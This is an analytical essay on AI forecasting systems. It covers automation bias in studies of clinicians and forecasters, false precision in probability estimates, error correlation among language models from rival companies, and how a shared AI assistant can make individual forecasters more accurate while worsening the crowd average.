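Epic's model predicts sepsis for every patient, and the outcome is known within days, so a hospital can test it on thousands of cases in a few months. Even so, the Michigan study came three years after the model's release. A company that buys AI forecasts about mergers and new laws might not collect a thousand resolved questions in a decade. The sepsis results don't show how accurate those forecasts would be, but a seller's figures can mislead in the same way if the seller defines the event differently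 from the buyer or tests on easier cases. Dutta's hospitals ran the model for more than five months without showing anyone its scores, and a company could likewise test an AI forecaster on its own questions before acting on the answers.

### When people follow a wrong answer

Those studies measured the accuracy of the scores, not what doctors and nurses did with them. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A nurse might not recheck one of the 1,709 patients in Michigan who had sepsis but no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by giving antibiotics to one of the roughly 6,100 patients with a false alert.

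AI forecasts can cause both kinds of mistake. Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI how likely each of its suppliers is to go bankrupt. The manufacturer may not check the accounts of a supplier given a 4% chance, and it may cancel a sound contract with one given 60%.

Errors of commission are easier to study because experimenters can make the machine wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.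 The experiment shows that experts can defer to a machine against their own training, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work, because the product was simulated and made to err often after a perfect start.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to reading an AI forecast, because some participants saw a language model's stated confidence. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the probability that each of their answers was right. Working alone, they expected to get 70% right and got 66%, so they were overconfident by about four points. Some then saw a language model's answer, others saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, and everyone could revise.

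The help made people more accurate, by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more than that. Seeing the answer alone added 4.2 points of overconfidence, and seeing the model's confidence as well added 7.6. The stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. People who had been sure of their first answer hardly moved, so the effect came almost entirely from those who had been unsure:

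| What unsure participants saw | Rise in accuracy (points) | Rise in overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Sun and colleagues show in a simple economic model that better answers can leave people worse off if the extra confidence leads them to invest too much. A trader who is right slightly more often but doubles every bet could lose money in the same way.

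The models in the experiment, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and all of them greatly overestimated their own accuracy. AI forecasters go through a statistical correction and have a record on tournament questions, so users may have more reason to trust their confidence. But on kinds of questions where nobody has tested them, users have the same problem as Sun's participants, who couldn't tell how reliable the model's confidence was.

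Wrong answers can even be more persuasive than right ones. In the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw only a language model's answer agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. But forecasting also has questions where the obvious answer is wrong and a user has no reason to doubt a machine that gives it.

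### When people ignore a good one

Other experiments found that people make too little use of AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from using a model that scored higher than they did, although the scores alone don't show whether they rejected its advice or failed to ask the right questions.

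A trial with real patients found no sign of deference either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but they might have ignored it or simply agreed with it.

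*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured reliance on advice in a forecasting task. Its 69 participants made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave the advice, which is the share of the gap between their first forecast and the advice that they closed. Someone who moved from 40 to 60 after seeing advice of 80 gave it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was similar for advice from a personal AI (0.41) and from a human expert (0.44). When participants saw forecasts from both a company's AI and a personal AI, the weight on their own first forecast was 0.35, according to a separate statistical estimate.

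Whether 0.41 is too much or too little depends on how good the AI is. If the two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination uses this weight:

Best weight on the AI = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the best weight on its forecast is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the AI's error is twice the person's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Someone who always moves 41% of the way toward the AI's forecast underuses the good AI and overuses the bad one. To avoid both mistakes, people must know how reliable the advice is and adjust for it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that they may not do this when an opaque algorithm gives them advice in words, such as that one outcome is more likely than the other.

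Several conditions affect whether people defer too much or too little. One is self-confidence, as Sun's participants showed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. False alarms can have the opposite effect, since staff who see eight or more alerts for each real case may start to ignore them all, including the true ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

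Most of this suggests that buyers of AI forecasts will defer too much. They usually ask because they have no firm view, and they can't check the answer until the event happens or the deadline passes. Specialists are more likely to dismiss a good forecast. An organisation could easily make both mistakes if its executives trust forecasts too much and its analysts trust them too little.

### What 7% and 8.8% can and can't tell a reader

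Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In the four-system study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at MetroHealth.

AI forecasters often state probabilities more exactly than the evidence allows, which is called false precision. For example, on Astral Codex Ten's question about whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

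The three forecasts agreed closely, but that could easily be because they shared an assumption. In its explanation, FutureSearch relied on fifty years of failed vaccine research and called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If the other two also assumed that medical research will continue at roughly its past pace, and AI instead speeds it up dramatically, all three forecasts are too low.

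The outcome in 2040 won't show which figure was better, and telling 7% from 8.8% would take a large number of similar forecasts. For events that happen about 8% of the time, this is roughly how many it takes to measure the frequency to within 1.8 points either way, with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.018² ≈ 870 resolved questions

No forecaster has 870 resolved questions about whether a disease will halve over 14 years.

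Small changes in the reasoning can also change the answer by more than the gap between the two companies. According to FutureSearch's explanation, the science has to work, the treatments have to pass trials and win approval in time, and enough people have to use them. If there are four such steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each step has a 55% chance instead, the overall chance is about 9%. Nobody can tell whether the chance that Americans will accept regular nasal sprays against colds is 50% or 55%.

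The final percentage also hides the developers' choices. Repeated runs differ, and the hobby-sized forecaster with three teams accepts a spread of 2%, which is wider than the gap between 7% and 8.8%. A statistical correction can change the forecast far more. AIA Forecaster tests a constant of √3, which turns a raw forecast of 18% into about 7%. FutureSearch and Preseen may use a different correction or none, but a customer who sees only the final figure can't tell. Developers can choose such constants only by looking at questions that have already resolved, and none of those was about 2040.

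The wording was also ambiguous, which led the human superforecaster to give a range. Colds could halve while other respiratory infections did not. FutureSearch noted in its explanation that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the whole population, and that the pandemic distorted the baseline for later comparisons. So 7% might be the chance that infections halve, or the lower chance that they halve and someone can prove it.

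The difference between 7% and 8.8% matters to a funder who ranks projects by multiplying each one's chance of success by its benefits. Using the higher figure makes the project look 26% more valuable, which could move it above a rival because of noise. The difference matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the project is a long shot.

### Ways of showing uncertainty

Experiments so far give only weak support to the obvious remedy of showing users how uncertain a forecast is. They mostly tested answers to questions with a known solution, not forecasts. Putting a confidence figure next to the answer made Sun's participants more overconfident.

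*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that gave a language model's uncertainty for its whole answer, for separate relations within the answer, or for each token (a word or part of a word). On a five-point scale, participants' average confidence in their own final answers was 4.25 with no uncertainty display, 4.09 with one figure for the whole answer and 3.96 with figures for separate relations. The token display made no significant difference. The displays lowered confidence by similar amounts whether the model was right or wrong, although a display that helped people spot errors should have lowered it mainly when the model was wrong.

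*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. An AI forecast with 212 sources does not meet that condition for someone who wants an answer in five minutes.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. A company could easily do this by having staff write down their own probability before opening the AI forecast, but the AI would still influence them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, all the participants made their own forecast before seeing advice from a company's AI, and that advice still had an estimated weight of 0.65. The study had only 69 participants, and the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.79.

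The best displays for AI forecasts would be a calibrated probability and a range, such as the human superforecaster's 5–10%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* lists calibrated probabilities and confidence intervals among the forms of advice that future experiments could test. It also suggests telling people afterwards how accurate the AI and their own first judgements were, so they can learn how much weight to give each. For a forecast about 2040, that feedback would come 14 years after people had to decide how much to trust it.

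## Whether models from different companies make the same errors

Checking one AI forecast against another from a different company is useful only if the two tend to be wrong on different questions. Error correlation measures how much two forecasters miss on the same questions and in the same direction. At 0, one forecaster's errors do not help predict the other's, and at 1, the two sets of errors rise and fall together.

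*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from rival companies and concludes that they amount to "a single oracle with noise". But much of that correlation could appear even if the models had nothing in common.

### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each prompt contained the question and its background text, and asked for a probability with no reasoning. This set-up is much simpler than that of an AI forecaster that searches the news.

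The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. GPT-4o's errors correlated at 0.82 with Claude's and 0.75 with Gemini's, and Claude's correlated at 0.74 with Gemini's. Because the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were confident and right. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78.

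All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The average of their forecasts would be about 11 points too high, because averaging can't remove a bias that all three models share.

The effect of correlation on an average follows from a standard formula. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of them has the same error correlation, r:

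Variance of the average's error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With r = 0, the variance falls to σ²/n, so ten forecasters have a tenth of the variance of one. With r = 1, it stays at σ² however many there are. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would do equally well:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would raise it only slightly, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 here. Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, but that is the limit for an unlimited number.

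### How much correlation the outcome produces

This measure is weak because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two people who answer 50% to every question both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even if neither copied the other.

Forecasters with real knowledge have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose two forecasters each have a private informant who is right 80% of the time, and the informants never talk to each other. Each forecaster says 80% when their informant expects the event and 20% otherwise. On average, each forecast is 0.32 too low when the event happens and 0.32 too high when it doesn't. Over many questions with even odds, the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.64, even though they have no source in common.

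A more general calculation, which is not in Spiro's paper, gives the correlation to expect when two forecasters have independent information. It uses the Brier score, B, and the variance of the outcome, V, which is the share of questions that resolve yes times the share that resolve no (0.25 when the two are equally common). It assumes that both forecasters are calibrated and equally accurate, and that among questions with the same outcome, one forecast does not help predict the other.

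A calibrated forecaster's errors average zero, so their variance is B. Calibration also means that the covariance of the forecasts with the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts, which is V − B. Dividing by V shows that the average forecast is higher by 1 − B/V when the event happens than when it doesn't. The outcome itself is higher by 1, so the average error is lower by B/V. Both forecasters' errors shift by this amount, and under the assumptions they have nothing else in common. The shift gives them a covariance of V × (B/V)² = B²/V. Dividing by the variance of the errors, B, gives the baseline:

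Correlation expected from independent information = B / V

At even odds, a Brier score of 0.18 gives a baseline of 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. Scores like that are ordinary. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models forecasting live prediction-market events scored between 0.18 and 0.22, which would put the baseline between 0.72 and 0.88 at even odds. If fewer than half the questions resolve yes, V is smaller, so the baseline for a given Brier score is higher. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the related point that a low Brier score doesn't by itself show how much a model has worked out about a question.

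For two forecasters with different Brier scores, the same reasoning gives √(B₁ × B₂) / V. The table applies this formula to Spiro's models, assuming that half the questions resolved yes, because the paper does not report the actual share.

| Pair | Measured, all 568 questions | Baseline | Measured, 414 questions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
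| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

On the full set, only the pair of GPT-4o and Claude is far above the baseline. On the smaller set, all three pairs are below it, probably because the models were not calibrated and the baseline therefore doesn't fit them. If the baseline did fit, the result would mean that the models tended to err in opposite directions, which is implausible.

Poor calibration can change the baseline a great deal. If the two informants were right 75% of the time, but the forecasters trusted them too much and said 95% or 5%, each forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.23. Their errors would correlate at only 0.33, far below the 0.91 that the formula gives. A correlation of 0.77 would be good evidence of shared mistakes if Spiro's models were overconfident in this way, but it might not be evidence of them at all if the models were underconfident.

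A better test would calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, because the outcome is the same within each group. Spiro doesn't report these correlations. The shared upward bias is stronger evidence than the 0.77 correlation, since a calibrated forecaster's errors should average about zero over hundreds of questions.

The effective number can mislead for the same reason. The formula is correct for the plain average of the forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much the forecasters know between them. By the formula, the two forecasters with private informants count as 1.2, and a hundred such forecasters count as less than 1.6. The plain average of the hundred forecasts would be around 68% for an event that happens, but someone who counted what the hundred informants said would almost always know the answer. A statistical correction that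 pushes the average away from 50%, as Platt scaling can, would recover some of the accuracy lost by averaging.

Spiro calls the models' correlation of 0.77 three to five times higher than that of human forecasters, citing a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues. That comparison is doubtful because the human range is so low. At even odds, calibrated people with independent information would need Brier scores of 0.025 to 0.075 to have such low correlations, which is better than the 0.084 the whole Metaculus crowd scored on Spiro's questions. The human range may come from a different kind of forecast, or from individuals whose forecasts are very noisy. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

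### Measuring disagreement

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how much the forecasts differ from each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that splits the error of an averaged forecast into two parts:

Squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

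The last term doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone can calculate it on the day of the forecasts. In the earlier example of forecasts of 90% and 50% for an event that happens, the two squared errors average 0.13, and the average forecast has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the disagreement term, which is the square of each forecast's 0.2 distance from the average.

On the question about respiratory infections, FutureSearch forecast 7% and Preseen forecast 8.8%. Each forecast is 0.9 percentage points from their average, so the disagreement term is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Averaging the two would barely reduce the expected error, whatever happens in 2040. But low disagreement doesn't show that forecasters share a mistake, because two excellent forecasters would also agree.

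Aitchison and colleagues, who all work for Mantic, wanted to know which models to combine. They tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They did the research for each question in advance and gave every model the same prompt containing it, so some of the similarity between the forecasts may come from shared evidence.

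GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more from the rest. The researchers then tried all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

They measured how much each model mattered by finding the best team without it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best team scored about 1.7 points lower without Grok 4 and about 0.6 lower without the specially trained model. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro alone lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could replace it. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but no other model made up for its absence.

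The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate differences between teams, and they calculated no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models robust and the sizes of the differences only indicative, but with so few questions even the ranking could change. An unusual model also isn't always worth adding, since a model that disagrees because it is usually wrong raises the first term of the identity as well as the second.

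### Choosing the same wrong answer

If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. Multiple-choice questions have several wrong answers, so it is more informative when two models choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of agreement in more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards.

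| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The widely quoted 60% therefore comes from the smaller group of models. Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of people who err choose one wrong answer and 15% choose each of two others, two people who err independently will choose the same one about 54% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²).

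Models sometimes appear to make the same error because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Differences between pairs of models are harder to attribute to the questions, because every pair answered the same ones. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers on HELM 2.2 points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, about 5.5 points for each model in a pair that was one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become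 more similar as the models become more capable.

If this holds for forecasting, customers who choose the two most accurate systems will tend to get two that make the same errors. But some of the extra agreement may come from the questions, which would be less worrying. The questions that strong models still get wrong are likely to be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers or with mistakes in the answer key.

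Company names are a poor guide to whether two models make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

In the same study, when one model marked the answers of a weaker one, it overestimated the weaker model's accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. A developer who uses one model to check another's forecasts could be falsely reassured in the same way.

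### What happens when everyone uses the same model

Economists and computer scientists studied monoculture before AI forecasters became competitive. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that decision-makers who share one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group than they would with independent algorithms. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) examined one way this might happen, the possibility that systems built from the same components produce similar outcomes. They were concerned that employers or lenders using related systems would all reject the same people.

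Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set of models, about 20% got none. The firms' decisions were far from independent even though their models were chosen separately, although some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, in which case the firms were right to agree.

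Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers on that study, argued in earlier work that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average, because firms still fill about the same number of posts and applicants whom the shared algorithm favours can choose among several offers. No similar benefit offsets the harm when companies all rely on the same wrong forecast about a shipping route.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

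Wang and Saxena also cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The finding comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) that involved no predictions of future events.

The ten forecasters were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024. They chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and bet on their choices in a simulated market. Begin and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong and found a correlation of 0.70 between the copies' records. The effective number of independent forecasters is therefore 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. One copy working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. The market of ten did so 67.6% of the time, a difference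 within the margin of error, and a market of forty copies did no better.

Copies of one model unsurprisingly make the same mistakes, but the experiment also compared Llama with three models of similar size from other companies. Their records correlated at 0.40, so ten forecasters with that correlation would count as about 2.2 independent ones.

Even 0.40 may overstate how much the models have in common. Records of right and wrong answers correlate whenever some questions are harder than others, even for students who take the same exam in different cities. TruthfulQA makes this worse because its questions cover things that many people get wrong. These numbers can't be applied to current AI forecasters, which use much larger models and search for evidence. The experiment does show that adding more copies of a model is a poor way to make a forecast more independent.

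### Why models share errors

Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences, and a shared basic design. The study did not test them against each other, but other evidence is relevant to each.

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so if most commentators expect a ceasefire to hold, the models will have learned from the same commentators. Spiro also found that the models' biases across subjects resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, which fits the idea that models learn mistakes from people's writing. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between copies of a model that had been trained only on raw text.

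Begin and colleagues have stronger evidence about preference training, in which developers adjust a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rise was even larger in a third comparison, but that model did little better than guessing before this training, which by itself keeps the correlation low.

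These experiments show that preference training makes one model answer more consistently, but not that it makes models from different companies more alike. It might, if companies reward the same style of answer. Testing that would require measuring the correlation between different models before and after preference training.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often than other pairs. The comparison can't show the effect of the general design that nearly all large language models share.

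AI forecasters can also acquire shared errors after training. Aitchison and colleagues note that the leading systems still rely mainly on off-the-shelf models, so two start-ups may sell forecasts from the same model. Their search agents may read the same news reports, and both may copy the same market price. But search could make forecasts less alike if the agents find different evidence. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) published forecasts by seven recent models, with and without web search, for all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. These data could help to settle whether search makes forecasts more or less alike.

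Finally, some shared errors are unavoidable. If the available evidence supports only a 5% chance of a coup and the coup happens, every good forecaster will have called it unlikely, and changing the models would not have helped. Whether an error was avoidable matters to a developer trying to improve a forecaster, but not to a hundred companies that all have staff in the country, because the coup affects them either way.

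### How far mixing models helps

Many AI forecasters average several runs of one model, which reduces errors that vary from run to run but not those that recur each time. Begin and colleagues tried to make copies of a model differ more by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject specialist, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

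Combining different models can improve forecasts more, depending on which models are used. In Mantic's tests, combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* gives more encouraging results from a larger data set. It covers 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, arranged in 16 groups that each had more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 groups, the researchers found a pair of weaker forecasters whose weighted average beat the group's best single forecaster. In the other five, the best pair came within 5% of the best single forecaster's Brier score. The researchers set the weights using separate questions, and the improvement was generally more than recalibrating one forecaster could achieve. But they had about 70 pairs to choose from in each group, so a customer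 who picked a pair without such data should expect less improvement. Adding more models did not consistently help.

People seem to gain more from averaging their predictions than models do, at least on some tasks. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 researchers and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. The task was to predict patterns in existing data, not future events. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

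| Task | Average person | Human crowd | Average model | Model crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, race | 0.411 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Single features, gender | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
| Pairs of features, race | 0.128 | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.528 |

On the first task, individual people and individual models were about equally accurate, but averaging improved the people's score by 0.173 and the models' by 0.059. The human crowd's lead on that task was statistically significant, but its lead on the second task and the models' lead on the third were not. The human crowd kept its advantage on single features when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size, so the difference in crowd size (73 people against 25 models) does not explain it.

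This is a fairer comparison of people and models than Spiro's, because both groups did the same task. It suggests that someone who already has a good AI forecast may learn more from a competent person's forecast than from another AI's, even if the person is no more accurate. That advantage depends on the person forecasting without consulting the same models.

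## Human forecasters who share an AI assistant

When many people consult the same AI before making a forecast, each can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Everyone's forecast picks up the AI's errors, and averaging can't remove these shared errors. This matters wherever people rely on an average, such as the consensus of stock analysts, the crowd forecast on Metaculus or a company's poll of its staff.

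### How better forecasters can make a worse crowd

Suppose 100 people estimate a country's wheat harvest. None of them is biased, and each has an error variance (average squared error over many such questions) of 1. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has an error variance of 1/100.

Now they all see the same AI estimate, which also has an error variance of 1 and whose error is unrelated to theirs. Each person takes the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's:

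Variance of one person's error = (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

Variance of the crowd average's error = (0.01 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.25

Using the AI halves the variance of each person's error but makes the variance of the crowd's error 25 times as large. Averaging the crowd's forecasts cancels most of the people's own errors but leaves half of the AI's error. This happens even though equal weighting is the best way for one person to combine two equally accurate estimates. On these assumptions, a group of three is equally accurate with or without the AI, and any larger group is less accurate with it.

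Real forecasters read much of the same news, so their errors overlap before any AI is involved. If the errors of any two people correlate at 0.2, the average of 100 has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 0.21. With the AI, the variance rises to (0.21 + 1) / 4, or about 0.30. The crowd still becomes less accurate, but by far less than if its errors had been independent, because it was less accurate to begin with.

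A better AI can reverse the result. If its error variance is 0.25, each person minimizes their own error variance by giving it a weight of 0.8. Each person's variance then falls to 0.2, and the crowd's becomes 0.2² × 0.21 + 0.8² × 0.25, or about 0.17.

| People's errors | AI's variance | Weight on AI | One person, without and with AI | Average of 100, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
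| Correlated at 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Correlated at 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 → 0.2 | 0.21 → 0.17 |

More generally, let C be the variance of the unassisted average, V the AI's variance and w the weight that everyone gives the AI. The assisted average has a variance of (1 − w)²C + w²V. It beats the unassisted average when:

V / C < (2 − w) / w

If people give the AI a weight of 0.5, its variance must be less than three times that of the crowd's average for the crowd's forecast to improve. At a weight of 0.8, it must be less than one and a half times. Whether the AI helps therefore depends on how much weight people give it and on how it compares with the crowd's average, rather than with a typical member. The average of a large crowd whose members know different things already has low variance, so it is hard to improve, and relying on the AI can easily make it worse.

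The best weight for the crowd to give the AI is C / (C + V). Even the crowd in the last row of the table, which gains from the AI, gives it too much weight. That crowd uses 0.8, but the best weight is about 0.45, which would reduce the variance to 0.11.

These figures assume that the AI's error is unrelated to people's errors, which is optimistic, since language models learn from what people write. In the last row, the crowd's gain disappears if the correlation between the AI's error and the error of the crowd's average is above about 0.54.

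If the AI is far better than the crowd, people may have nothing useful to add. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which forecasters compared pairs of start-ups. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the more successful one in nearly four out of five comparisons, while the best human results were three out of five. Combining human judgements with the AI's was less accurate than using the AI alone. A shared assistant does little harm in such a case, because the independent human judgements it replaces would have been of little use.

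### An experiment with a good and a bad assistant

The main experiment on AI help with forecasting took place in November 2023. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed the forecasts of 991 participants recruited online. They estimated six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot.

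Some participants had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast. None of the assistants could search the internet.

Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the bad one. The researchers had expected the good assistant to help more. When they asked the assistants directly, the good one overestimated the number of migrants by 20% and the bad one by 471%.

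A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, explains much of this puzzle. Many people may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The bad assistant gave large numbers, and its group's median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher than those of the other groups and happened to be much closer to the truth. The table shows the errors with and without that question, in units of the control group's standard deviation.

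| Group | Individuals, six questions | Medians, six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Medians, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the bad assistant made individuals more accurate and the group medians less accurate, as in the wheat example. The good assistant improved both. The bad assistant's estimates were too high on all six questions. Someone with no idea how many migrants arrive in a month can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so even an estimate nearly six times too high may help them. But a group's wild guesses fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel out, whereas a shared overestimate biases the median upward.

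The pattern is suggestive at best. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and when all six questions are included, the group with the bad assistant had the best medians. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that their data show no consistent harm to the wisdom of crowds. The medians are also ambiguous. The paper introduces them as the accuracy of each group's median forecast, but its description of the calculation could also mean the median of the members' errors, which would describe a typical member rather than the crowd.

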